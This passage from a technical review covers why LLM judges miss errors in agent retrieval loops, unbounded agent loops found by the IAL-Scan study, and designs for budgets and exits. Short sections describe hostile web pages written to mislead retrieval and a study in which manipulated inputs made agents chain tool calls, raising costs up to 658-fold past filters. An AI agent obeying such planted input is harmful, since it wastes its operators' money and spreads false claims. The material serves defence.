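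Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again helped little, because the model repeated the same error in 79% of cases. These models therefore resemble the third row of the table on chains, in which the judge adds two percentage points. When the verdicts fed into a five-turn loop, at least two-thirds of the initially wrong answers on every dataset ended up wrong and accepted, and at most 5.9% ended up right. Medical images are difficult for small models, so the failure rates may be much lower for text and for larger models.

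Calibrating a judge cannot remove its bias toward its own work. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that calibration only makes such a judge's estimate of the wrong quantity more precise, and concludes that no fix within one model family makes the judge independent.

### Using a different model

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even across companies.

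Suppose a judge answers the question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. If the judge is wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and their wrong answers match on 60% of those, it accepts 30% of the first model's errors. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, it would accept 17%.

Judges may share fewer errors when they check work against a list of requirements. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges. The sets of cases they got wrong overlapped by an average of only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. This is consistent with the finding of Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong. Even if two models rarely fail on the same case, they can still tend to choose the same wrong answer when they do.

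*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the options directly, using 30 programs, tutorials and scripts produced by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. The table shows the share of errors that each pair of reviews found.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude twice, each in a fresh session | 42.7 |
| Claude in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 | 56.7 |

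The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain could come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. A fresh session alone raised Claude's F1 score for finding errors only from 27.1% to 28.6%, which could be due to chance. The large benefit of a fresh context that Khullar and colleagues found may therefore not extend to finding planted errors.

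Adding copies of the same model does not make up for a lack of independence either. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems, producing nine answers per problem, and accuracy was 83.0%. A majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

### When outside checks help

An outside check helps when it uses information that the first model did not. Running a test on a program does this, and the result does not depend on which model wrote the code. But the test covers only the behavior its author thought of, and few retrieval questions have an equivalent test.

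Citations are the closest substitute. In the Billy Giles example, a judge could compare "Giles died in Dublin" with the cited page before the next search and stop the error in round one. Checking only the final sentence at the end is less useful, because a page about Ireland supports the claim that the country uses the euro. The check also fails if the cited page is about another person called Billy Giles.

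A wrong answer is less likely to pass such a check if the judge is asked a narrow question. After finding that models repeated their errors, Jin and colleagues had the judge examine one visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, without showing it either answer. This reversed 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. For the Giles question, a similar check would give the judge the page and ask where he died, without mentioning Dublin.

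The check also has to reach the model that writes the answer. Pagadala and colleagues placed the page with the answer at the top of an agent's first search results, but the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Putting the decisive passage directly into the context worked better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron compared with an irrelevant passage. Even then, in 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron used up its 20 rounds without giving an answer.

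### False and hostile documents

A false page can start the same chain of errors as a misreading. If the page about Giles had named Dublin, the model's first sentence would have matched its source, and both the citation check and a second model with the same page would probably have accepted it. The loop handles the error the same way whether the page's author made a mistake or meant to mislead, but a hostile author can do more damage by writing the page to match likely queries or publishing the claim in several places.

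Liang and colleagues list "unverified source reliance" as one of six causes of failure. It includes trusting a search preview without opening the page and using a weak source where the question calls for an official one. Together with two other causes, it accounts for 30.9% of the failures. Liang and colleagues planted no false pages, so this figure does not show how well a deliberate attack would work.

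Experiments with false claims from a user give a rough indication of how much a false retrieved page could lower accuracy. In the spatial test by Nam and colleagues, a wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by an average of 39%. In the test by Pagadala and colleagues, a user who insisted on the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, even though the right answer was in the context. When gpt-oss gave up a right answer under this pressure, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the false claim. A false page could have a smaller effect, because models may give a user's claim more weight than a retrieved page.

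A second source helps only if it is independent. If each of two sources has a 5% chance of being wrong about a fact, and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. If the second copied from the first, both are wrong 5% of the time. A judge that counts supporting pages can therefore mistake five copies of one claim for strong evidence. The choice of query also affects whether an error can be caught. A search for "Billy Giles place of death" could find a page that contradicts the answer "Dublin", but a search for which country Dublin is in could not.

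## Loops that do not end and limits that fail to cover them

A run that carries an error from round to round still ends, usually with a wrong answer, but some loops may not end at all. In a July 2026 study, Hou and colleagues call these infinite agentic loops. An agent can keep repeating model calls, tool calls or other costly steps because the loop has no effective bound, meaning one that covers the whole repeated path and does not depend on the model's output. The definition concerns the code, so a program can have the fault even if every run so far has ended.

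Many of these programs contain an exit or a limit. In one example from the study, a function in the open-source project bisheng calls models from the company Moonshot in a loop. The loop continues while the finish reason in the model's reply is "tool_calls" or missing. If the model requests a web search, the program adds the request and a response to the message history and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools, so it continues if the model keeps searching, and the history grows with each search.

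The function also contains a `break` for requests for any other tool, but it exits only the inner loop over the model's requests. The finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the outer loop calls the model again. If the unsupported request came first, the program has added nothing to the history, so the model receives the same messages as before.

### A planner that retries until its output parses

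LiteRAG, another project in the study, has a planner that requests a plan from a model and parses the reply. In simplified form, it works like this:

```
1  success = False
2  while not success:
3      while not success:
4          reply = model(prompt)
5          try:    plan = parse(reply);  success = True
6          except: pass
7      if rejected(plan):  success = False
```

If the reply does not parse, line 6 discards the error and the inner loop calls the model again. If it parses but the program rejects the plan, line 7 resets the flag and the outer loop starts over. Neither loop has a retry cap, a timeout or a token budget.

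Random parsing failures would rarely matter. If 5% of replies failed to parse, independently of each other, ten failures in a row would happen about once in ten trillion requests. The danger is that the model makes the same formatting mistake every time on a particular request. Line 6 discards the error message, so the next call doesn't include what the model needs to correct.

Capping only one of the loops would not guarantee that the program stops. If only the inner loop is capped, at three attempts, a plan that parses but fails the later check restarts the outer loop, which resets the inner counter to zero. A cap of three passes on the outer loop alone has no effect if no reply ever parses, because the program stays in the inner loop and the outer counter never advances. Capping a single counter that increases at line 4 and never resets during the run would stop the program in both cases.

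### An assistant that prompts itself again

The second case comes from ai-virtual-assistant, which NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint for developers. Its main function runs a `while True` loop that calls a model with access to tools. If the reply contains a tool call or usable text, the function returns it. If the reply is empty, the function adds the instruction "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts.

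Hou and colleagues list a limit on context size among the missing protections, but on its own it would stop this loop very late. If the history starts at 10,000 tokens and each call adds a 10-token instruction, a hundred calls read about 1.05 million tokens, 95% of them from rereading the original history. The history grows by only about 1,000 tokens in that time. With a 128,000-token context, the loop could make nearly 12,000 calls before filling the window. A cap of two or three attempts would end it almost immediately.

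### What LangGraph's step limit misses

NVIDIA's function has the form of a LangGraph node, since it receives a state and a configuration and returns an update. LangGraph's recursion limit would not stop the loop inside it, because the limit counts super-steps and, according to LangChain, a plain function inside a node runs within that node's super-step. A node that calls the model a thousand times therefore uses one super-step. According to the reply to nirgi on LangChain's forum, the framework checks the count after a super-step finishes, so the check does not run if a node never returns.

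The limit does cover cycles between nodes. LangChain's troubleshooting page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* gives an example in which node a leads to node b and b leads back to a, with no exit. A developer could restructure NVIDIA's loop in the same way, so that the node makes a single model call and a conditional edge sends empty replies back to it. Every retry would then take a super-step. The loop would still need its own cap, because the Python default allows about 10,000 super-steps.

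Newer versions of LangGraph also have limits that apply inside a node. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* describes a retry policy that allows three attempts by default, including the first. By default, it does not retry after a `ValueError`, the type of error that Python's JSON parser raises for malformed text. A developer who wants it to can add the error to the policy and keep the limit, instead of writing a loop like LiteRAG's.

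The same guide describes two timeouts. A run timeout limits the total length of one attempt. An idle timeout ends an attempt only if nothing happens for a set period, and by default each new token or tool call restarts its clock. The assistant's loop restarts the clock with every call, so it could run indefinitely under an idle timeout alone. In "heartbeat" mode, only an explicit signal from the developer's code restarts the clock.

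A run timeout is not a reliable limit either. LangGraph can retry after a timeout, and each retry restarts the clock, so three attempts of 120 seconds allow about six minutes. Timeouts work only in Python and only for asynchronous nodes, which return control to a scheduler while they wait. According to LangChain's *TimeoutPolicy*, a timeout cannot fire while other code blocks the scheduler. NVIDIA's function is asynchronous, but after the first empty reply it appears to make blocking calls to the model. If so, the loop never returns control to the scheduler, and a run timeout would not end it.

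### How the scanner finds uncovered loops

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for these faults in source code without running it. It first records every loop, recursive call, model call, tool call, change of state, exit and limit in a project. It also translates the conventions of eight agent frameworks into the same terms. Without this step it would miss many loops, since two LangGraph edges can form a cycle in code that contains no `while`.

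The scanner then connects these records in a graph and searches for cycles by finding strongly connected components, groups of nodes in which every node has a path to every other. It ignores exits at this stage because they describe how a cycle might end, not whether it can repeat. It keeps a cycle if an agent can reach it and each pass makes a costly call or adds to the state. It drops common harmless loops, such as those that read a list page by page.

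The scanner identifies what controls whether each remaining cycle continues. This can be a fixed rule in the code, the model's output, a tool's result, some outside state, an error, or a mixture of these. An exit that depends on the model does not count as a bound. A parsing error controls continuation in LiteRAG's inner loop, and the model's output controls it in NVIDIA's assistant.

Next, the scanner checks whether a limit covers the cycle. A limit counts only if it constrains whatever controls the loop, or a part of the program that contains the whole repeated path. Suppose an evaluator keeps sending work back to an agent that may take ten turns each time. The cap limits the length of each visit to the agent but not the number of visits, so the scanner reports the outer cycle.

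The scanner counts a framework's default limit as a bound, even one as high as LangGraph's in Python, so a loop it treats as covered can still be expensive.

In the last automatic step, GPT-5.5 received a short extract of the code for each unclear case and could suggest removing the case from the list, but it could not add cases. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed each remaining finding.

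### What the scan found

The researchers scanned 6,549 Python projects from GitHub, each with at least one star. They included applications and left out tutorials, isolated examples and the frameworks themselves. The code analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 reduced these to 74 findings, and the reviewers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects.

| Failure pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
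|---|---|---|
| Retries without a bound | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a bound | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective bound | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the process without a bound | 7 | 2 |
| Loops through a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

By definition, all 68 failures lacked a strong bound. A failure could also have several other root causes. A tool's result controlled the retries in 28 cases, and the model's output controlled termination in 26. The loop had no exit in 23 cases, and 21 involved a workflow cycle without a verified bound. In 19 cases the state grew with each pass, which can eventually fill the context window.

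LangGraph accounted for 23 failures and AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, for 22. Hou and colleagues do not compare these counts with the number of projects that use each framework, so the two frameworks are not necessarily riskier than the others.

The six false alarms were real loops, but the scanner failed to connect them to their bounds. One capped tool calls at two, for example, and others kept a counter outside the loop body. The scanner also missed seven failures that the researchers found when they examined 239 further locations flagged by two simpler methods.

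The step that uses GPT-5.5 is less stable than the rest. Three runs of the scanner produced the same 340 candidates, but their final lists included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. In another of the study's tests, the scanner ran without the check for bounds and found 60 confirmed failures, the same number as the complete scanner found in its third run. That test therefore does not establish how much the check contributes.

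In a comparison with the scanner, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had up to three minutes for each of the 264 projects. It found 50 of the 68 failures and raised 140 alerts in total. This comparison has a different weakness, because the list of 68 came from the scanner, which therefore could not miss any of them by this measure.

### Why this is not a failure rate

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the share of agents or runs that fail to stop may differ, because the scanner finds faults in code and does not measure how often anything triggers them. LiteRAG's planner, for example, fails to end only if the model keeps producing replies that do not parse or plans that the program rejects, which might never happen with a reliable model. A company may also have protection outside the project's code, such as a server timeout or a spending limit on its account with the model provider.

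Gaps in the search suggest that the true number of faults is higher. The seven missed failures came from the 264 projects with at least one candidate, and the researchers did not search the other 6,285 projects in the same way. The scan covered only Python and eight frameworks. It also left out loops whose lack of progress is visible only in the meaning of the text, as when an agent rewords the same useless query until it reaches its cap.

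The sample is not weighted by use, so a project with one star counts as much as one with thousands of users. It also excludes companies' private code. Calculating a failure rate would require logs from working systems that show the total number of runs and how many ended only because an outside limit or a person intervened.

### Two expensive runs

The best-documented example of what such a failure can cost comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Pogorelec (2026) covered it for the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. According to a summary by Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, a financial company had an agent correct discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool that was supposed to format the record failed. With no attacker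 involved, the agent kept trying to fix the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. It also disrupted live transactions.

These figures work out to more than four calls a second at about $3.30 each. A limit of 100 calls would have ended the run after about $330. A daily spending report would have arrived after all the money was spent.

In a second, smaller case, *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that an agent belonging to Branden Jenkins, head of the billing company Maxio, wasted $1,000 in tokens in one weekend. The agent drew on a prepaid balance. According to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026), Jenkins had set the balance to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it reached zero. Whatever the agent was doing, a balance that refills automatically cannot end a run. A budget limits a run only if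 the program stops when the money runs out and a person has to approve more.

### Inputs written to prolong a run

A person can also cause a long run deliberately. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot change the program but can supply a question, a document or a web page that influences what the model does next. A retrieval loop is exposed to such attacks because it reads text written by strangers.

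Tech Times' *AI Agents Can Be Tricked Into Burning Cash* (2026) describes a study in which manipulated agents made long chains of tool calls, raising the cost of a query by a factor of up to 658 while still completing their tasks. Filters on prompts and outputs did not catch the attack.

Since the task succeeds, a check of the final answer finds nothing wrong. A test for progress may also pass if each call differs from the last and returns something new. Limiting the length of each reply does little, because the number of replies is still unlimited. The effective limit is a total budget for the run, enforced by code regardless of the text. If an ordinary query costs two cents and the budget is twenty cents, an attack can raise the cost of one query tenfold but not 658-fold. The developer also needs a budget for each user, because an attacker can send many queries.

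### Several exits in one loop

A loop needs more than one exit, because a budget that stops an attack is a wasteful way to end a run that already has its answer. Ran, Alaofi and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at the MMU-RAG NeurIPS 2025 Competition*, describe a prize-winning research system, R2RAG, that combines three exits. It stops when

$$(T > 20{,}000) \lor (\text{Cov} = 1) \lor (i \ge 5),$$

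where $T$ is the number of tokens collected, $\text{Cov}$ is 1 if the model judges that the evidence covers the question, and $i$ is the number of rounds. Only the middle condition depends on the model's judgment. If the model, the small Qwen3-4B, never reports that the evidence is complete, the other two still end the loop.

All three exits lead to the same step, which writes an answer from the collected documents, so the user cannot tell whether the system found enough evidence or ran out of rounds. The Modular RAG pseudocode has the same problem. R2RAG also has no separate exit for when the search service is down. If a search returns no documents, R2RAG rewrites the query and tries again, which can help if the query was bad but not if the service is down.

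A fuller design has five exits, each with its own result:

| Order | Exit | Test | What the program returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Budget | Before each call: can the run afford this call and a final answer? | The best supported answer so far, marked as incomplete |
| 2 | Fatal error | After the call: is this an error that a retry cannot fix? | The error and the evidence collected before it |
| 3 | Verified success | Does the answer pass a check outside the model that wrote it? | The answer with its sources |
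| 4 | No progress | Have the last few rounds added anything? | A partial answer and a list of what is missing |
| 5 | Round cap | Was this the last permitted round? | A partial answer, marked as cut off |

The program must check the budget before each call, because it cannot recover what the call uses, and it must reserve enough for the final answer. It tests for success before checking the round cap, so that an answer found in the last permitted round counts as finished. It also tests for success before testing for progress, because a repeated answer can look like a lack of progress but may be correct.

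The judge checks for fatal errors before success because a failed call may leave only an old answer in the state. Fatal errors are often easy to tell from temporary ones. LangGraph's default policy, for example, retries after a server-side error from a web service, but not after the service rejects a request as invalid. The formatting failure in Mandiant's case was fatal because the same empty value would make the tool fail again.

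The success test is the hardest exit to supply in a retrieval loop. The closest substitute for running a test is checking citations, which does not prove that the answer is right. If the only evidence of success is a statement in the model's output that it has finished, the program should label the result as unverified. The other four exits do not depend on that statement.

### Detecting a lack of progress

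The simplest test checks for repeated actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version that turns each tool call into a hash, a short code that is identical for identical calls, and looks for repeats among the most recent ones. The program should first put the arguments in a standard order and remove differences in capitalization and spacing. It also needs to store enough calls, because if it stores only the last two, it will miss a run that cycles through three queries.

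Like the duplicate check in Algorithm 6, an exact comparison misses reworded queries. Using an embedding model to compare the queries' meanings catches more of these repeats, but it can confuse queries that need different answers, such as "Which country is Belfast in?" and "Which county is Belfast in?", which differ by one letter.

Comparing what the searches return avoids much of this difficulty. A program can count the documents in each round that are new to the run and raise an alarm after two rounds with none. This would have exposed the repetition in the twelve-round run described earlier, but it would miss a search that keeps finding new, irrelevant pages.

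Another test, also in the *Hitchhiker's Guide*, checks whether the state has changed. The developer has to choose which parts of the state to compare. NVIDIA's assistant adds an instruction to its history after every empty reply, so the full state changes every time even though nothing useful has happened. Comparing only the evidence, the open questions and the current answer would detect the loop after one retry. The comparison also has to exclude timestamps and round counters for the same reason.

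All of these tests can also stop a run that is working normally. An agent waiting for a long job may check its status ten times and get the same reply until the job finishes. A call for the next page of a list can look identical to the previous call if the service keeps track of the position. In a multi-hop question, a search may leave the answer unchanged but find a fact that the next search depends on. A deadline is a better way to control waiting. For the other cases, the program can count a repeat only when both the call and its result are the same.

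Requiring more than one sign of trouble also helps, because false alarms add up over the rounds just as false stops do. If a healthy run has an independent 10% chance of looking stuck in each round, a rule that stops at the first sign would wrongly end 57% of eight-round runs, while a rule that requires two signs in a row would end about 6%. When a run really is stuck, the stricter rule stops it one round later.

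After the first alarm, the program can switch to another source or return to the round where the current line of search began, and end the run only if there is another alarm. These extra attempts have to count against the same budget, since otherwise each change of approach would start a new one.

### Nested limits and a shared budget

Limits that look small can multiply. Suppose an outer loop allows 5 rounds, an agent inside it can take 10 steps per round, and the program tries each step up to 3 times if it fails. The run can then make

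$$5 \times 10 \times 3 = 150$$

calls, although no setting is higher than 10. If each attempt also has a 120-second timeout, the run can last five hours. All of these limits work as intended, and every path has a bound.

If an ordinary question takes two rounds of four steps and few calls fail, it needs eight or nine calls. The limits allow 150, which is more than 16 times as many. A run is most likely to reach that maximum because of a persistent fault. If a service is down and the program treats every failure as temporary, it can use all 150 calls without a single success.

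A shared call budget is a better remedy than lowering the separate limits. Three rounds of five steps with two attempts each allow at most 30 calls, but these limits would also stop a question that needs seven steps in its first round and two in its second, which is nine calls in all. A shared budget of 30 calls has the same maximum but allows the calls to be distributed freely across rounds and steps. The separate limits can stay in place to prevent one step or round from using up the whole budget.

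For this to work, every attempt has to draw on the same counter, including retries, calls by sub-agents and calls by the judge. Hou and colleagues advise framework developers to provide default budgets that carry across the whole repeated path. When several branches run in parallel, each must reserve its call before making it. Otherwise, two branches can both find one call left and both use it. If the budget is in tokens or money, the program has to reserve the most the next call could use.

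The counter must also survive failures. When a LangGraph node times out, the framework discards the attempt's state changes before retrying. If the node keeps its call count in that state, the count loses the calls from the failed attempt, although the developer still pays for them. LangGraph's untracked values reset when a run resumes from a checkpoint, so a count kept there can be lost too. It is safer to keep the counter outside the graph, in a service that every model and tool call must pass through and that blocks further calls once the budget is spent.
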